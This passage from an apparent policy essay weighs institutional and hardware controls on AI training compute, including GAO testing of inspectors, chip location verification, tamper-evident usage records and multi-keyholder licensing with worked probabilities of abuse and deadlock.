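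Congress would have the Government Accountability Office (GAO) run the whistleblower line and secretly test inspectors by planting violations. A president can dismiss an inspector general, but only Congress can remove GAO's head, who serves for 15 years. But the Supreme Court ruled in 1986 that an official whom Congress can remove may not carry out the laws, so GAO could report that inspectors had missed planted violations but couldn't order anyone to fix the problem. Every year it would publish the number of inspections, the share of chip time that nobody could explain and the share of planted violations that inspectors found.

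| Failure | What the plan does about it | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Technology outruns the limit | Commission must publish tests of legally trained models and respond to them | Clusters too small to register |
| Inspectors lose vigilance | GAO plants 30 violations a year | Operators who learn to recognise or imitate the tests |
| Capture | Endowment, rotation, published results | Rule-makers who share the industry's outlook |
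| Repurposing | Intrusive powers expire; penalties for misusing data | A secret legal interpretation, or an emergency order |
| Political reversal | Registration is permanent; GAO keeps testing | Repeal, or a president who dismisses the commissioners |
| Outlasting its purpose | Renewal votes every six years | Registration and chip limits that never come up for a vote |
| Cheating by rival states | Nothing | The whole problem |

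Political reversal is the largest domestic gap. After *Trump v. Slaughter*, a president could probably replace the commissioners with people who would approve every application. Dangerous runs would then be legal, and GAO's numbers could still look excellent if inspectors kept finding every planted violation.

The plan also responds slowly. Suppose the inspectors at several sites stop reading the power logs in January. GAO's tests go badly during the year, it publishes the results the following spring, a committee holds a hearing that summer, and new managers arrive by autumn. Fixing a failure of vigilance within two years would be fast. But a facility with 10,000 H100s can reach the MIRI draft's limit in about 28 hours, so a developer who noticed the lapse before GAO did could finish more than 500 forbidden runs before the new managers arrived. Only a control that stops the chips during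 a run could prevent that.

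## Technical limits on what the monitor can see and do

Some engineers want to build such a control into the chips, together with limits on what it can reveal or block. The next government could change a law against misusing a monitoring tool and would still have the tool. If the tool can do only a few things, the next government inherits only those abilities. Under the MIRI draft, for example, inspectors receive a developer's code and could pass it to a trade official. If they received only a signed statement that a training run had stayed below 10²⁴ FLOP, they would have little useful information to pass on.

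*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) describes the most complete design. Each AI chip would sit in a sealed case with a small "guarantee processor", and all data entering or leaving the chip would pass through that processor. The processor could count the chip's operations and sign statements about them with a secret key. Any attempt to open the case would erase the key.

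If the processor only verifies, it signs statements when the chip's owner asks for them, and the owner can refuse. Petrie and colleagues think this would give governments no coercive power they didn't already have. If the processor also enforces rules, the chip won't run forbidden computations, so it could stop an illegal training run partway through. But whoever controlled the rules could also block other computations.

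### Where a chip is

To check a chip's location, a server sends it a random number, which the chip signs with its key and sends back. The signature shows which chip answered, and the delay limits how far away it can be, because no signal travels faster than light. If the round trip takes 10 milliseconds, the chip is within 1,500 kilometres of the server. Using several servers can narrow the area further, but the method doesn't reveal what the chip is computing.

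IAPS's *Location Verification for AI Chips*, a think tank study, found that a software version would be feasible and estimated its cost at under $1 million over several years, with a few dozen servers. Ansari's April 2026 survey of hardware controls rated the software version "near-term", meaning it still needs engineering work but no fundamental research.

*Tracking AI Chips*, a September 2026 report from CSET, a Georgetown University research group, is less favourable to location checks. It predicts that they will produce useful leads on smugglers, but at a "non-trivial" cost and with shortcomings that have received too little attention. It recommends that a certified third party run the servers, which would also put another organisation between the data and the government.

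Chipmakers have given mixed signals about whether they can track their chips. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, whose members include Nvidia, called proposed tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Representative Bill Foster says Nvidia's staff privately told him the company could meet the requirements, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). The Decoder's *Nvidia develops location tracking for AI chips* reports that Nvidia has already developed optional software that can indicate which country a chip is in.

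Tech Policy Press' *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage* argues that a chip's location means little without context. A chip in Singapore might be serving an American company or an intermediary with ties to China. This seriously weakens location tracking as an enforcement tool, but it also makes it harder to repurpose, since a map of chips reveals very little about anyone.

### What a chip has done

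A record of chip use is tamper-evident if nobody can change it later without leaving a trace. During training, the chip would regularly save a copy of the unfinished model and compute a hash of it, a short code that changes if anyone alters the data. The developer would keep the copies and give inspectors only the hashes. Inspectors could later pick a few segments of the training run, ask for the copies saved at the start and end of each, and have a trusted computer repeat the training in between.

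Inspectors could detect false entries in a register by reading only a small part of it. If 100 of 10,000 entries were false, checking 300 at random would find at least one of them 95 percent of the time. The other 9,700 entries could stay private.

Ansari puts this method, and chips that count their own operations, in the "requires R&D" category, meaning they are technically plausible but have no working prototype. Rival states may not trust the processor that writes the record. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) presents a way to record everything that enters or leaves a cluster without a processor that all sides trust. The recording supplies only raw evidence of how the chips were used. Somebody else has to decide which jobs to permit and check that the declared jobs followed the rules.

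### Proof without disclosure

Guarantee processors could combine their counts into a single statement, such as "this model took less than 10²⁴ FLOP", without revealing the exact figure or how the model works. Cryptographers can also prove mathematically that a computation was done correctly, but this takes a lot of computation. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues, 2026) notes that existing systems take hundreds of seconds to prove one answer from a model with billions of parameters. The paper's own method checks a sample of the computation and takes milliseconds, but it offers statistical assurance instead of a full proof, and it covers a finished model's answers, not its training.

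Companies already sell a related technology called confidential computing, which isolates a computation even from the machine's owner. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) describes a Microsoft service that lets outsiders verify which versions of a model and its instructions are approved to run. Ansari's September survey found that 15 of 20 methods for governing models in use rely on commercial technology.

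Training is harder to monitor. According to Ansari's April 2026 survey, confidential computing on AI chips did not yet work for jobs spread across many chips, and frontier training uses thousands. Scher and Thiergart estimated in November 2024 that engineers could design and test one kind of guarantee processor in under two years and then add it to existing chips. Seventeen months later, Ansari reported that these processors still had no working prototype.

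A cruder tool would limit the connections between groups of chips. Scher and Thiergart give the example of 128 chips with fast links between them but a very slow link to the outside. The chips could still be used to answer users' questions, because text needs little bandwidth, but they couldn't efficiently join a large training run. Inspectors would need access to the cables but not to any code. This limit is becoming less useful as advances in distributed training let developers train across slower connections.

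### Several keys for one decision

A chip could also block a large run until several parties had signed a licence for it with their own keys. This is the least developed of the tools, and Ansari rates it "speculative" because nobody has built a prototype or settled who would choose the keyholders and what should happen if one doesn't respond.

Suppose there are five keyholders and each has a 10 percent chance of being corrupted, independently of the others. If three signatures are enough, the chance that at least three keyholders are corrupted is

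10(0.1)³(0.9)² + 5(0.1)⁴(0.9) + (0.1)⁵ = 0.0086,

or about 0.9 percent. If all five must sign, the chance is (0.1)⁵, or 0.001 percent. But honest keyholders may also refuse a legitimate request, through excess caution or because they want something in return. If each has a 10 percent chance of refusing, the three-signature rule blocks the request 0.9 percent of the time and the five-signature rule 41 percent of the time.

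| Signatures needed | Abused | Blocked | Abused if three keyholders answer to one government | Abused if there is also a 2% chance that all five fail together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 of 5 | 0.9% | 0.9% | 10% | 2.8% |
| 4 of 5 | 0.05% | 8% | 1.9% | 2.0% |
| 5 of 5 | 0.001% | 41% | 0.1% | 2.0% |

The fourth column counts the three keyholders as one person, because a government that turns abusive can give all three the same order. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* expects states to make their representatives vote as a bloc, so appointing more keyholders from the same country would add little protection. The last column includes the risk that all five keyholders might guard their keys with the same faulty software. With that risk included, requiring five signatures instead of three lowers the chance of abuse only from 2.8 to 2.0 percent. With one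 American and one Chinese keyholder, as the MIRI draft's paired inspectors would suggest, the same assumptions give a 1 percent chance of abuse and a 19 percent chance of deadlock.

The licensing rule that best protects chip owners from abuse is the worst one for enforcing a halt, so the choice of rule depends on which failure is worse. *International Security Applications* suggests that a licence from any one of several major states could be enough to keep a chip running, so that all of them would have to agree before anyone could disable it. With five states, the chance of a wrongful shutdown would be 0.001 percent, but there would be a 41 percent chance that at least one state was corrupt and could keep a forbidden cluster running.

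Rules also need regular updates. Petrie and colleagues would have chips stop working unless their owners installed a new version every three months or so. If all five keyholders had to sign each version and each had a 10 percent chance of refusing, all four updates in a year would go through only 12 percent of the time. *International Security Applications* would therefore require everyone's signature to change the rules but let a majority, for example, extend the existing ones. With the same chance of refusal, all four extensions in a year would go through about 97 percent of the time.

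Keyholders could still blackmail one another under this arrangement. With only three keyholders, two could threaten to let the chips lock unless the third gave way. Unanimity also means the keyholder least worried about AI decides whether the rules get stricter. But under majority voting, other states could slow down a type of chip used mainly by one country, so the major powers would probably insist on a veto.

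### Turning hardware controls to other ends

The Chip Security Act, before Congress since May 2025, shows how a narrow control could grow. It would require location checks on advanced chips within 180 days. The government would then study further features, including ways to reduce a chip's performance, and could make them compulsory within two years, according to CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership*. Foster, a cosponsor, plans a stricter bill next year under which an advanced chip would need a licence to operate. A licensing system could turn a chip off, which location checks alone can't do.

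The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit that supports the act, replies that companies would hold the location data and notify the authorities only if they had credible evidence of smuggling or tampering. It rejects comparisons with the Clipper Chip, a 1990s encryption device with a built-in way for the US government to read messages. Reporting a location is less intrusive than giving the government access to messages. But an amendment submitted to the House Rules Committee (2026) in June would let the Commerce Department require a report whenever a check failed, which is much weaker grounds than credible evidence. The act is not yet law. On December 3 the chairman of the Senate Banking Committee backed a group of chip bills that lawmakers want to add to the annual defence bill, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026).

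Foreign buyers also have reasons to worry about controls built into chips. In the summer of 2025, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia over claims that its H20 chips contained location tracking and a remote off switch (Schneier 2025, *China Accuses Nvidia of Putting Backdoors into Their Chips*). Whether or not the claims were true, a control that one country runs alone can make its rival more suspicious. Designing the control jointly might reduce that suspicion. Petrie and colleagues want the whole design open to inspection, and *International Security Applications* suggests that each side could build one of two processors that must agree before the chip works.

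More precise controls might also be more tempting to misuse. *Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance* (2026) objects that most existing proposals would only allow a chip to be turned fully on or off, and proposes hardware that could slow it by degrees. This would spare legal users a complete shutdown, but it would also let officials punish a company mildly, which they might do more readily than switch off its data centre. The paper describes most enforcement hardware as policy proposals rather than buildable designs, so these dangers are some way off.

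### Updates, old chips and fixed limits

If a chip accepts updates, an update can remove its restrictions. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) notes that an update could also change how the chip accepts later updates. Five keyholders could therefore agree, perhaps in an emergency, to require only three signatures from then on.

Designers could make some limits permanent. *Resourced Authority* (2026) points out that the real authority lies with whoever holds the key that signs licences, and proposes building into the chip a maximum that no licence can exceed. A ratchet would let the rules become looser but never stricter. Chips could also permanently allow small computations, a guarantee that *International Security Applications* compares to a bill of rights.

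All of these would protect users from a later government, but they would also stop that government from responding to new dangers. A limit fixed in the chip would allow more capable models every year as training became more efficient, and a ratchet would keep regulators from tightening the rules. The fixed limit would also block larger models that researchers had learned to train safely.

Each new generation of chips also needs a new decision to include the controls. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (2025) says new hardware takes years to design and longer to displace older chips, and *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) predicts that those older chips will run for years with few or no guarantees. If computing capacity kept growing at its recent rate of 2.6-fold a year, chips made after the controls became compulsory would supply 62 percent of it within a year and 94 percent within three.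 If capacity stopped growing and owners replaced a fifth of their chips each year, the new ones would supply only 60 percent after three years. Peter Barnett warns that the risk depends on whether the unmonitored chips are enough for a dangerous run, so even a small remaining share could matter.

### What the tools could prevent

These tools should do most to reduce distrust between states. A government could check that a rival was keeping an agreement without seeing the rival's best models, so states might accept inspections they would otherwise refuse. Peter Barnett suggests that if states couldn't trust any monitoring method, they might have to switch off their chips and let the other side's inspectors confirm it. Losing the income from existing models would give each state a stronger reason to leave the agreement.

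Chip-based monitoring could make repurposing harder or easier, depending on the design. Location checks and simple signed statements would leave officials with much less information to misuse. Controls that can disable chips would give officials a power they don't have now, and they could still use other laws to demand whatever the chips kept private. Chips also can't detect a user's intentions. Petrie and colleagues note that a chip can't distinguish searching software for flaws to repair from searching it for flaws to exploit. Officials who wanted to know the purpose would have to investigate the people involved, which is the surveillance these tools were supposed to avoid.

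The tools would do nothing about falling compute needs, since better algorithms would also run on the small and old clusters that the controls don't cover. They could slow a political reversal but not prevent one. A new president might dismiss an AI commission in a day but couldn't change the rules on existing chips without the other keyholders' agreement. A country that could make its own chips could still produce new ones without the controls. If the whole industry did so while capacity kept growing 2.6-fold a year, those chips would supply most of the world's computing capacity within twelve months. *International Security Applications* observes that no country can yet make frontier chips entirely on its own, and that governments could deliberately keep production divided between them. China is spending heavily to end its dependence on foreign suppliers.
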